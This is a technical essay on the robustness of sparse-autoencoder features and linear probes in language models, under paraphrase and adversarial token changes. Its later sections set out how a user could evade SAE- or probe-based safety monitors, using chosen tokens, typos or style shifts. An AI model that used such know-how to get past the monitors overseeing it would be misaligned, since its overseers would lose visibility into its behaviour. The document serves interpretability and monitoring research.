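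| How the features were chosen | Switched off | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least active on the original text | 28% to 34% | 0% |
| Active on only one of two unrelated texts | 85% to 92% | 57% to 64% |

The synonym test used only the selection method in the top row, so the closest comparison for single features is probably 0% for synonyms against about 30% for the worst token, not 90%. The later round's results don't break down the 90% by type of selection, but they describe the search as less effective for features chosen from the original text alone.

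Comparing two texts makes the search more successful partly because it excludes features that are active on almost everything. Such features can easily be among the ten strongest in the top row, but the bottom row leaves out any feature that both texts activate. The bottom row also doesn't favor features that are strong on the original text. Its features are more specific to the content, which makes them closer to the ones a user would want to rely on, so the most useful missing measurement is how often a synonym switches them off.

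Li and colleagues also tested two features from Neuronpedia that have recognisable patterns of activation. They measured each feature at a word that activated it, left that word in place, and replaced an earlier token. This switched off the feature at all six positions they show. The examples show that the effect doesn't depend on the extra words they add to the end of their other inputs. Because the examples demonstrate successes, they can't be used to estimate how often such replacements fail.

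### Separating the kind of token from the search

The drop from about 70% overlap to about 25% has two possible causes, because the adversarial test differs from the synonym test in two ways. Synonyms keep the meaning, while the search may use any token, including ones that make no sense in the sentence. And the synonym result is an average, while the search keeps the most damaging token at each position. A test with four cells can separate these differences:

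| | Average over tokens | Worst token |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 66% to 73% | empty |
| Any token | empty | roughly 20% to 30% |

To fill the bottom-left cell, a tester would replace words with random tokens and average the overlap. To fill the top-right cell, the tester would find the most damaging synonym at each position. Three invented pairs of results show what could be learned:

| Random token, average | Worst synonym | Likely explanation |
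|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | Replacing a word with something unrelated does most of the damage |
| 65% | 30% | Selecting the worst case does most of the damage |
| 65% | 65% | The damage requires a search among unusual tokens |

In the last case, neither the type of token nor the selection has much effect on its own. Someone who measured only the two filled cells could not tell this case from the others.

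Filling the worst-synonym cell would take almost no extra work. Li and colleagues already have 50 variants per input, so they would only need to report the lowest overlap as well as the mean. For the selected single features, the existing result already covers the worst case. If the reported zero is exact, none of the 50 synonyms switched off a feature. The search must then have succeeded on these strong features by using tokens outside the 50 synonyms, perhaps because those tokens are more unusual or because the search could try more of them.

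A fair comparison would use the same number of candidates in both rows. The tester could try 50 synonyms and 50 random tokens at the same positions and report the mean and minimum for each set. The tester would report the full search, which can draw on vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, separately.

Nobody has published results for random token replacements on these SAEs, but another experiment from the first round gives some indication of their effect. Li and colleagues took the disruptive tokens they had found for one model and used them on the other. Because the tokens weren't selected using the second model, they were closer to an unselected sample for that model. The table shows the remaining overlap after one replacement in Art & Science texts.

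| Model tested | Token found for this model | Token found for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 59% |

Transferred tokens lowered overlap to 7 to 17 points below the synonym range. Choosing the token for the model itself lowered it by another 36 to 44 points. This suggests that the gap in overlap comes mostly from choosing the token for the model and less from the type of token.

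A random token would probably do less damage than a transferred one, because a token that disrupts one model may also affect something the two models share. Selection would then matter even more. However, the two models divide text into tokens differently, so a single token for one can become several for the other. The synonym range also comes from the later round, which used more datasets. The transferred tokens give some reason to expect the second of the three invented patterns, but they can't replace a test with random tokens.

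They also don't show what a search limited to synonyms would find. An experiment on images suggests that such a limit could make a large difference. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task where they knew the true boundary between classes. Adversarial errors were possible almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only images the task could have produced, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, on images that a person would also find difficult.

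Several of the published tokens from Li and colleagues' search come from programming code or another writing system, so sentences containing them are unlike most of the text people use SAEs on. Limiting the search to synonyms would exclude these tokens, much as Kindermans and Staats excluded impossible images. It is unknown whether feature losses would also fall by 90%, because a language model's activations and a TopK cutoff differ from images and a classifier trained on one task.

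### The gap from taking the worst of many tries

Even if synonyms and arbitrary tokens were equally disruptive on average, the worst of many would look much worse than the mean. Suppose a feature survives each paraphrase with probability 0.95, and that the paraphrases are independent. The probability that it survives all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The same feature therefore scores 95% if a tester averages the results and 8% if the tester looks for a single failure.

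| Survival per try | All 10 tries | All 50 tries | All 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

The feature needs about a 99.9% chance of surviving each try to have a 95% chance of surviving 50 tries. The same rate is too low to give it a 95% chance of surviving 1,000. Any readout that sometimes fails is less likely to survive many tries than a single one, whether it is an SAE feature, a linear probe or a person reading quickly.

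Real paraphrases of a text are not independent, however. They share a source, and a feature that was far above its cutoff on the source will tend to survive all of them. The 8% assumes that every text has the same 95% survival rate. Other distributions with the same average give very different results:

| Survival rate on each text | Average survival | Survives all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every text | 95% | 8% |
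| 0.999 on half of texts, 0.901 on the other half | 95% | 48% |
| 1 on 95% of texts, 0 on the rest | 95% | 95% |

Loss rates differ greatly with the active margin, so the first row is probably too pessimistic for real features. A tester can check this by reporting the survival rate for each text separately. In the last row, searching for the worst paraphrase adds no failures, because every failure comes from a text on which the feature never survives.

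The same reasoning applies to overlap, which varies continuously. If the overlaps for different synonyms follow a bell curve, the lowest of 50 will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. With a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest of 50 would be about 52%, and the lowest of 1,000 about 44%. The standard deviation would have to be about 20 points for the lowest of 50 to reach 25%. Reporting the spread of the synonym results would show whether ordinary variation could account for most of the gap.

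### The gap from moving in the worst direction

Geometry provides a second reason to expect a gap. Leaving out its cutoff, a feature's score is a linear function of the activation:

s = w·h + b

where w is the feature's row of encoder weights. If a change moves h by a vector δ of length L, the score changes by w·δ. This is largest when δ points along w (or directly against it), in which case the score moves by L‖w‖. As with the activation noise described earlier, a random shift typically changes the score by only L‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of dimensions of h. The worst shift is therefore more effective than a typical random shift of the same length by a factor of

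L‖w‖ ÷ (L‖w‖/√d) = √d

The activations of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so the factor is about 60. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and the feature's score is 1.0 above its cutoff. A shift of length 1.0 directly against w lowers the score to the cutoff, while a random shift has to be about 60 units long for its typical effect to be as large.

This follows from a known result about classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries curve only gently. Their estimates were very accurate for the image classifiers they tested.

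An SAE meets the curvature condition more easily than most networks. In a JumpReLU SAE, the activations at which a feature's score equals its threshold form a flat surface. In a TopK SAE, the boundary consists of flat pieces, one for each competitor that can tie with the feature for the last of the k places. These pieces can meet at sharp corners, so the formula is exact only while one competitor matters.

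Fawzi and colleagues also analysed adversaries that can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times longer than the smallest unrestricted one. With 36 of Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, or 1%, it is about ten times longer, but still about six times shorter than random noise with the same typical effect.

A tester who knows how often noise switches off a feature can work out the distance to the nearest activation at which it fails. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the relation for a linear boundary:

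distance to nearest failure = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension and μ is the share of noise draws that cause a failure. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function used for active margins. The typical length of the noise itself is σ√d. For d = 3,584, this gives:

| Noise draws that switch the feature off | Distance to the nearest failure | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
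|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 36 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 26 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 19 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 13 |

Even if a feature almost never fails under noise, some small change will still make it fail. Cutting the failure rate under noise fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, less than doubles the distance to the nearest failure. So a large gap between a feature's stability under noise and its stability in the worst case does not by itself indicate a defect in the SAE.

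Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several image classifiers, including some trained to be more robust. For most test images, the nearest error was roughly as far away as it would be with a linear boundary. They also used a mathematical result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes failures at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance for a given failure rate. Replacing a linear feature with a more complicated readout would therefore not remove the gap unless it also reduced the failure rate under noise.

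For overlap, the expected factor is smaller because the worst-case shift has to disturb many features at once. Suppose 100 features have encoder directions at right angles to each other, and a shift of length L lowers all their scores equally. Each score falls by L/√100 = L/10, while a random shift typically changes it by L/60, so the worst shift is only about six times as effective per feature. Real encoder directions are not all at right angles, so a search could find a more effective shift along a direction that many features share.

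### Why changing a token is not like adding random noise

The factor of 60 applies only when shifts can point in any direction and all have the same length. Token changes meet neither condition, so we cannot use √d to predict the 45-point gap between the synonym and adversarial overlaps.

An adversary who replaces a token has to choose from the vocabulary, which may not contain a token that moves h in the exact worst direction. If 100,000 tokens each moved h by the same length in an independent random direction, the best of them would lower a feature's score by only about 4.4 times the typical amount, which is about 7% of what an unrestricted shift of that length could do. Under this assumption, √d is far too high an estimate of the gain from searching the vocabulary.

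But replacing a word changes h along directions that the model uses to represent words, grammar and topics, not in random directions. The SAE learned its features from activations that vary along those same directions. If typical token changes stay within about 100 dimensions and a feature depends mainly on those dimensions, the relevant factor is √100 = 10 instead of 60, because the typical change already has a larger effect on the feature.

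The shifts also vary in length. A synonym may move h by 15% of its length and a fragment of code may move it by 50%, in which case part of the gap in feature losses comes from the size of the shift. A tester can control for this by comparing feature losses among texts with similar relative shifts. Adding random noise of the same length as each token's shift would then show how much of the loss depends on the shift's direction.

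### What the probe check can establish

Li and colleagues attribute the adversarial losses mainly to the SAEs rather than the language models. Their main evidence is the probe check described earlier, in which no probe's missed detections rose by more than 4.5 percentage points, or 27 of its 600 altered texts.

This is good evidence that a broad property usually remained readable, but it doesn't show that the activation stayed the same. A linear probe's score depends only on one weighted sum of the entries of h, so in Gemma 2 9B, h could move any distance in the 3,583 dimensions orthogonal to the probe's weight vector without changing the score.

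The calculation for random shifts shows that a large movement of h can have little effect on a probe's score. Suppose that h has length 100 and that changing a token moves it by 60 units. If the direction of movement is random relative to a probe with weights of length 1, the probe's score typically changes by about 1. A text that began 5 units from the probe's boundary would almost always keep its classification. An SAE with 131,000 feature directions, applied to the same activation, would have many features close enough to their cutoffs to switch on or off, and many of those switches could accurately reflect the movement of h.

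The comparison is also uneven because the search selected tokens for their effect on the features, not on the probe. A fair control would search for the token that most disrupts the probe, under the same one-token limit. If the probe's misses then rose by 40 points, the features would no longer look unusually fragile. Li and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger if the misses still rose by only 4.5 points.

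Because the properties are broad, a feature can also seem to fail when it correctly switches off. For example, if a change removes the word "shares" from a business news title, a feature for share prices may switch off, as it should, while the probe still classifies the title as business news.

In the first round, Li and colleagues checked the models differently, by having each one summarise the sentence before and after the change. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two summaries had the same main topic. It found no notable difference for 95% to 100% of successful single-token replacements. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

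Those summaries depend on everything in the model's activations, so they test more than a single probe direction. However, the judge only had to decide whether the main topic was the same. In one published case, GPT-4.1-mini accepted a summary about an artist and her painting as a match for one about the artist's life. Many features could legitimately differ between the two. Like the probes, the summaries show that the model still represented the gist of the text, but not whether it kept the details that individual features represent.

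A more direct test would measure the relative shift of h under synonyms, random tokens and the worst tokens, and use a probe to check for each lost feature's concept. For example, synonyms might shift h by 20% and give 70% feature overlap, while the worst tokens shift it by 25% and give only 25% overlap. If the probes still detected the concepts, the SAE would be turning a slightly larger shift in h into a much larger change in features.

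## What the gap says about relying on features

Testing a feature with both harmless and adversarial changes usually gives one of four results. The feature is stable under both, stable only under the harmless changes, unstable under both, or unstable only where it is rare or weakly active. Each result narrows down whether the weak point is the SAE, the label or the language model, but no single result is enough to identify it.

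### What each result supports

A feature that survives both harmless and adversarial changes is responding to something that all the altered texts kept. A longer search, or a limit of five changed tokens instead of one, might still reveal a failure. Checking the feature's label requires separate evidence from texts that lack the concept, because a feature that is always active, or that responds only to wording the changes left in place, would also survive. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as switching the feature off and watching the output.

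We also can't infer much about the rest of the dictionary from one stable feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. An SAE could have many stable features and still miss most of what a model represents.

A feature that survives harmless changes but not adversarial ones behaves as high-dimensional geometry predicts for almost any readout. This result supports using the feature on text that nobody has tuned against it, but doesn't explain why the adversarial change worked. The model may have represented the altered sentence differently, which the SAE correctly reflected, or the change may have removed the concept that the label names. The SAE is at fault only if the activation h still contained what the feature responds to.

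When a feature also fails under harmless changes, the adversarial result adds little, because ordinary use will already expose the problem. The cause can still be any of the three. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 9B feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It separated English texts that contain the phrase "living room" from other texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations the AUROC fell to 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. The same behaviour would have counted as correct if the label had been "the English phrase 'living room'". The failure also doesn't show whether the SAE has another feature that covers living rooms in every language.

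Sometimes a feature changes because the model's activation h has changed. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a single typo rotates the activation at the misspelt token. The average angle in three models ranged from 43 to 56 degrees, whereas the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in the one model where this was measured. A feature that switches off at the misspelt token may therefore be reflecting a real change in h. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained, so the same feature could look fragile at one position and stable at another.

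The last result, in which only rare or weakly active features fail, supports trusting strong activations more than weak ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that small activations often don't seem interpretable. Bolik and colleagues found that features that disappeared when an adjective was added had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed. A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly describes only its strong activations, so ignoring weak ones means using the feature in a way that is closer to the evidence for its label.

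A user can ignore a weak activation on one text and lose little. Ignoring rare features loses more, because they represent concepts that seldom occur, including many of those a safety team cares about most.

### Who gains from a wrong reading

How much stability a feature needs depends partly on whether anyone would benefit if the person relying on it were misled. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as debugging a model or doing research, everyone wants the explanation to be right. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. In their example, a bank refuses a loan, and the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody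 can contest.

Li and colleagues borrow these terms for SAEs, but their adversary is usually a user who writes a prompt that misleads a monitor. Someone in the bank's position would leave the prompt alone and choose which SAE to run or which features to show. Tests that change the input therefore measure only the danger from the user.

A short formula shows why an average can be enough in a cooperative context. Let q(x) be how often a wording x occurs, and let m(x) be 1 if the feature misses it and 0 otherwise. Then

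share of cases missed = Σ q(x) m(x)

In the earlier example, a feature stays active under 49 of 50 synonym swaps. If the 50 wordings are equally common and people choose among them without thinking about the feature, it misses 2% of cases. An attacker who finds the failing synonym can use it every time, which changes q and raises the share missed to 100%, even though the feature is the same.

### Four uses of features

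| Use | Who might want to mislead the reader | Result that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | Usually nobody | Average survival, and texts on which the feature should stay off |
| Exploring a dataset | Usually nobody | Average survival in each group of texts |
| Explaining one output | Possibly the provider | Survival of each listed feature on that text |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Users who want to evade it | Worst case for a realistic attacker |

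**Labelling.** A label is a general claim about a feature, so the natural way to test it is by the feature's average survival over many texts. A low average may only mean that the label needs correcting. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Adversarial searches are useful for finding counterexamples, since a text that switches the feature off may show that the label is too broad.

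**Exploring a dataset.** Random losses mostly cancel when comparing how often a feature is active in two groups of texts. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of one dataset and 10% of another, and thin margins remove a quarter of its activations in both. The measured rates are then 22.5% and 7.5%, still a threefold difference. With 1,000 texts in each dataset, the standard error of the 15-point difference is only about 1.6 points. The comparison is misleading when the losses are uneven, for example because one dataset uses a prompt template that lowers the feature's activation.

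This use also has the clearest successes. Smith and colleagues compared a dataset of harmful prompts with a harmless one and noticed that one of the best features for separating the two seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Another feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammaticality judgements. When three language models were used to classify 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases.

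In each of these cases the researchers could read the texts and check, so they only needed the feature to find the right texts. Even whole active sets, which change a lot when the wording does, can be good enough for this. Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by how many features they shared and often got sensible groups, including one about political conferences. Other methods can make such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same problems in both datasets with ordinary logistic regression.

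**Explaining one output.** An explanation of a single output can't rely on averaging over texts. If a synonym replaces about 30% of the strongest features, three features in a list of ten may be there only because of the exact wording, and the reader can't tell which three. When the input isn't adversarial, the researcher can simply repeat the analysis on ten paraphrases and keep only the features that appear nearly every time.

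That doesn't help if the provider wants to mislead. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same decision by the same model and found that they disagreed about which facts about the person had mattered most. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so a provider can choose from many defensible explanations. A provider using SAEs can similarly choose the layer, dictionary width and training run. A recipient who distrusts the provider would want these choices settled before anyone sees the result.

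**Monitoring.** Some users want to evade a monitor and can choose their wording to do so, so average stability over harmless rewordings is the wrong measure. The right measure should be the worst case that an attacker could reach. Li and colleagues' search used gradients from the language model and the SAE, which a customer of a closed system doesn't have. An attacker also needs a useful reply, and a strange token that hides a request from the monitor may also keep the model from answering it usefully. A realistic test would specify the attacker's access and number of attempts, then count the requests that the monitor misses and the model still answers.

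Some attacks need no access at all. David and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately add the ordinary typos in their study without any effort. Harmless accidental changes like these become adversarial once someone learns that they work.

### The earlier dispute over saliency maps

Researchers argued about unstable explanations before SAEs became popular. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels, that most affect a model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and showed that popular methods often violate this. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made changes to images that a person would not notice and that left the classifier's answer the same. Small random changes could alter the saliency maps,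 and changes found by a search altered them drastically.

The maps' defenders could reply that the model was to blame. Take a model that outputs the larger of two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but it depends only on x₁ at the first point and only on x₂ at the second. A map based on the gradient correctly moves all its weight from x₁ to x₂, so making the map more stable would make it less accurate.

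This defence doesn't cover every method. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to random variations of the input, so running it twice on the same input can give two different explanations. This instability comes from the method. Whether an unstable explanation means a bad method or an unstable model therefore depends on the method and the model.

An SAE can be unstable for either reason. TopK selection resembles the max function above, so a small change in h can replace some of the active features. That instability comes from the SAE, whereas a large change in h comes from the model. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring h directly.

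*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) shows how useful this separation is. The study changed the batch size and numerical precision at which a model ran, which alters its activations very slightly. Linear probes gave almost the same classifications on a fixed prompt. On text that the model generated, their accuracy changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 percentage points, because the slight alterations had led the model to write different words. Where the words matched, only 0.12% to 0.15% of the classifications flipped.

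### Two readings of the gap

Li and colleagues conclude that without further denoising or post-processing, SAE features might be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight. Their best evidence is their targeted attack, which tries to make one text's features resemble those of an unrelated text. Changing a single token nearly doubled the overlap with the target. The highest overlap they reached was only about 15 points below the overlap between a sentence and a copy with one word replaced by a synonym. An attacker would want to make a harmful request's features resemble those of a harmless one in this way, and good average stability doesn't protect a monitor from this. Li and colleagues add that their results are not a verdict against SAEs, since better methods might isolate the reliable part of the signal.

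The reply is that any readout of a high-dimensional activation has this gap, so finding it in SAE features doesn't count against them specifically. A JumpReLU SAE feature is active when w·h + b is above its threshold, where h is the activation, and a linear probe flags a text when its own weighted sum of h is above a threshold. The two differ only in how their weights were chosen. If both fail equally often under random noise of the same size, then the smallest change to h that makes each one fail is also the same size.

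Overlap ratios also put SAEs at a disadvantage compared with probes, because a probe makes one prediction per text, while an active set may contain 100 features. If each feature had an independent 1% chance of switching off, at least one would switch off on about 63% of texts, even though each feature would be as reliable as a probe that fails 1% of the time.

On this view, it is useful to compare SAE features with linear probes that read the same activations for the same concept. If the features are at least as stable as the probes, their fragility comes from reading concepts from activations in general. A team that needs a monitor should use the probe if the features are less stable.

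### SAE features against linear probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison, for which they collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a baseline probe on h at the last token and an SAE probe on the features that differed most between the two classes. In eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. Three used other languages, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of tests of grammar and logic. On 300 altered texts per task, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on h.

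They then tested whether the drop occurred because the SAE probes had relied on features that matched the training set by accident. A language model ranked eight features per task by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This improved the AUROC on two of the three tasks they examined, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the original drop. They concluded that the relevant features often fail to carry over, as the "living room" feature did.

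In a test closer to monitoring, Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks. The test set came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as putting the text in capitals.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

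They also trained linear probes on ĥ, the SAE's approximation of h. These probes performed 0.0018 worse than a probe on h itself on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 worse on the new ones, so the information that the SAE discarded mattered much more once the prompts changed. This contributed to the team's decision to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE features to remove accidental patterns from the data, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

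Results are more mixed for less obvious concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single feature could show that a question is answerable from the text provided. On the dataset used to select the features, the best ones had an accuracy of about 0.8, against 0.9 for a linear probe. On other datasets, neither method was consistently better. Some features matched the probe on a similar set of questions, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. One layer had good features for several of the other datasets, but the search on the original dataset had not selected them, so at least part of the difficulty for this concept was choosing the right feature. Heindrich and colleagues also mention earlier work at Anthropic in which SAE features for detecting bioweapons questions generalised well to other languages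 in some settings.

Linear probes look less robust in more recent work than in the DeepMind result. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a near-perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be robust at the threshold used in practice.

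The size of the loss also depended on where the probe read. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.9 for these errors, most of which were near the end of the message. With typos in every second word, averaging reduced it from 6.9 points to 4.5. Where the probe reads may also help explain why Li and colleagues found that adversarial tokens barely affected their probes. They add words to the end of every text, so they read the activation several tokens after most of their changes, where the effect of a local change may have faded.

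Changes of style can do more damage than typos. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested linear deception probes on models told to write in one of eight styles, such as sarcastic or like a pirate. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe did no better than chance on any of the styles. The study attributes this to training the probe only on neutral writing. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) likewise found that linear probes for a model's uncertainty can be much less robust to new kinds of data than other probes, depending on how researchers train them.

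Theory also suggests that linear probes may not be the best possible readout. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a model that stores a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. If we ignore constant factors, a method that searches for the best sparse explanation of each activation needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions.

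They tested this with new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, a method might train on texts where concept A occurs with B and B with C, then be tested on texts where A occurs with C. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on such combinations in synthetic data. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a separate search for each activation did not solve the problem when the search used the SAE's own feature directions, but the search was almost perfect with the true directions. This suggests that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions, which a stability test on individual features could easily miss.

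### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies measured the gap between harmless and adversarial changes for both SAE features and linear probes. Kantamneni et al., Smith et al., and Heindrich et al. used fixed sets of new texts. The jailbreaks in Smith et al. targeted the language model, but nobody had searched for prompts that would fool the probes. Li et al. did run a search, but only against the SAE. The evidence therefore favours linear probes over SAE features on most changed inputs where both were tested, but doesn't show which is better in the worst case.

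To find out, a researcher would train a linear probe and an SAE probe on the same activations with the same labelled texts, and set both thresholds to the same rate of false alarms. Both would then face the same harmless changes. The adversarial searches would have to be separate, one against each probe, with the same number of attempts. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Readout | Missed after harmless changes | Missed after the worst change found | Gap |
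|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3% | 60% | 57 points |
| SAE probe, case A | 3% | 60% | 57 points |
| SAE probe, case B | 20% | 77% | 57 points |
| SAE probe, case C | 3% | 95% | 92 points |

In case A, SAE features have no special weakness, and the reply to Li and colleagues is right. In case B, the gap is the same size, but the SAE probe is worse for every use. Someone who reported only the gap would miss this. Case C would support Li and colleagues' conclusion most directly, because the SAE features would be as good as the probe for exploring a dataset but much worse for monitoring.

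## Making features more stable and checking that it worked

A user whose features drop out too easily can read the existing SAE more cautiously or train a new one. Reading it more cautiously takes less work, but researchers have tested this much less than retraining.

### Steps that need no retraining

| Step | Evidence that it helps under rewording |
|---|---|
| Ignore or flag features with thin margins | Margins predict losses, but nobody has tested the step as a repair |
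| Average over several paraphrases | Untested, apart from one related check |
| Use groups of related features | Untested, with indirect support from retraining studies |
| Choose an SAE with a smaller active budget | Tested on GPT-2 small, but results on other SAEs conflict |

Li and colleagues suggest filtering out features that are not robust, but they didn't test a filter. Huang and colleagues' figures for a Gemma Scope SAE suggest how well one might work. About 24% of the active features in their sample became inactive under paraphrase. Among features at least 0.546 above their thresholds, about 14% did, but this limit ignores a quarter of the active features. Among those at least 1.411 above, about 7% did, but this limit ignores half.

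It makes more sense to treat a feature with a thin margin as uncertain and check it another way, for example on paraphrases, than to raise the cutoff for every text. With a margin cutoff of 0.546, a feature whose margin slips from 0.60 to 0.50 would count as lost even though it never switched off.

A majority vote over five paraphrases of a text counts a feature as active if it is active on at least three of them. If a feature is active on each paraphrase with probability 0.8, independently, it will pass the vote 94% of the time. But a feature with a probability of 0.4 will pass only 32% of the time, so voting makes an unreliable feature less reliable. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because a feature that fails on one paraphrase of a text is more likely to fail on the others.

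*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected SAE features for five personality traits using 500 pairs of texts per trait. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the whole dataset and repeated the selection, and their features still passed the thresholds. The extraversion feature was active on 446 positive examples and 148 negative ones, while the openness feature was active on 208 and 113. Totals like these can stay about the same even when the individual texts that activate a feature change, so the check supports using the features to compare datasets more than using them to explain a single text.

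Counting a group of features as active when any member is active should help when a rewording moves information from one feature to another, such as from "maths" to "algebra". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* indirectly supports this, finding that the space spanned by a set of features recurs across training runs better than the individual features do. The features that failed to recur were also rarer, active 0.18% of the time on average compared with 0.44% for the others. However, the study retrained SAEs rather than rewording texts. Groups also cause more false alarms. If ten features are each wrongly active on 1% of texts, independently, the group is wrongly active on almost 10%.

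The evidence on which SAE to choose is mixed. In GPT-2 small, a smaller active budget made rare features more stable, and width hardly mattered. Tian and colleagues, however, found that wider SAEs were less sensitive and that sensitivity rose slightly with more active features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) changed specific attributes of the inputs to image models and found that the features of wider SAEs could match those changes less well. A team should therefore run the paraphrase test on each SAE it is considering.

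Stability alone is not enough reason to choose an SAE. The smallest SAE that Huang and colleagues trained, with 768 features and k = 16, had a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.795, compared with 0.585 for their widest. But its reconstruction error was three times as high, and its medium-frequency features had lower sensitivity (0.519, compared with 0.617).

### How pairwise rank stabilization works

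Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. Since thin margins predict which features drop out, they added a second term to the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE. It works on pairs of texts:

1. Take a text x and its paraphrase x′, average the model's activations over the tokens of each, and compute every feature's score on both.
2. List the features that are active on x. Call this set S(x).
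3. On x′, find the R features ranked just below the cutoff, in places k + 1 to k + R. Call this set H_R(x′). These are the features most likely to take a place from one in S(x).
4. Combine the scores of these competitors into a single number, B_R(x′).
5. Penalise the SAE for each feature in S(x) whose score on x′ is not at least γ above B_R(x′).

In symbols:

B_R(x′) = τ (log Σ_{j in H_R(x′)} exp(a_j(x′)/τ) − log R)

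L_rank = λ × average over i in S(x) of [γ − (a_i(x′) − B_R(x′))]₊

Here a_i(x′) is feature i's score on the paraphrase, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. B_R lies between the average and the highest of the competitors' scores, and a lower τ moves it towards the highest. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to reconstruction. The chosen settings were R = 8, τ = 1, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.004.

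Suppose R = 2 and the two competitors score 0.498 and 0.490 on the paraphrase, so B_R is about 0.494. Before multiplying by λ, three features from S(x) would receive these penalties:

| Score on the paraphrase | Position | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | Well inside the top k | 0 |
| 0.500 | Just inside the top k | 0.004 |
| 0.470 | Below both competitors | 0.034 |

Training reduces the penalty by raising the feature's score on the paraphrase or lowering those of its competitors.

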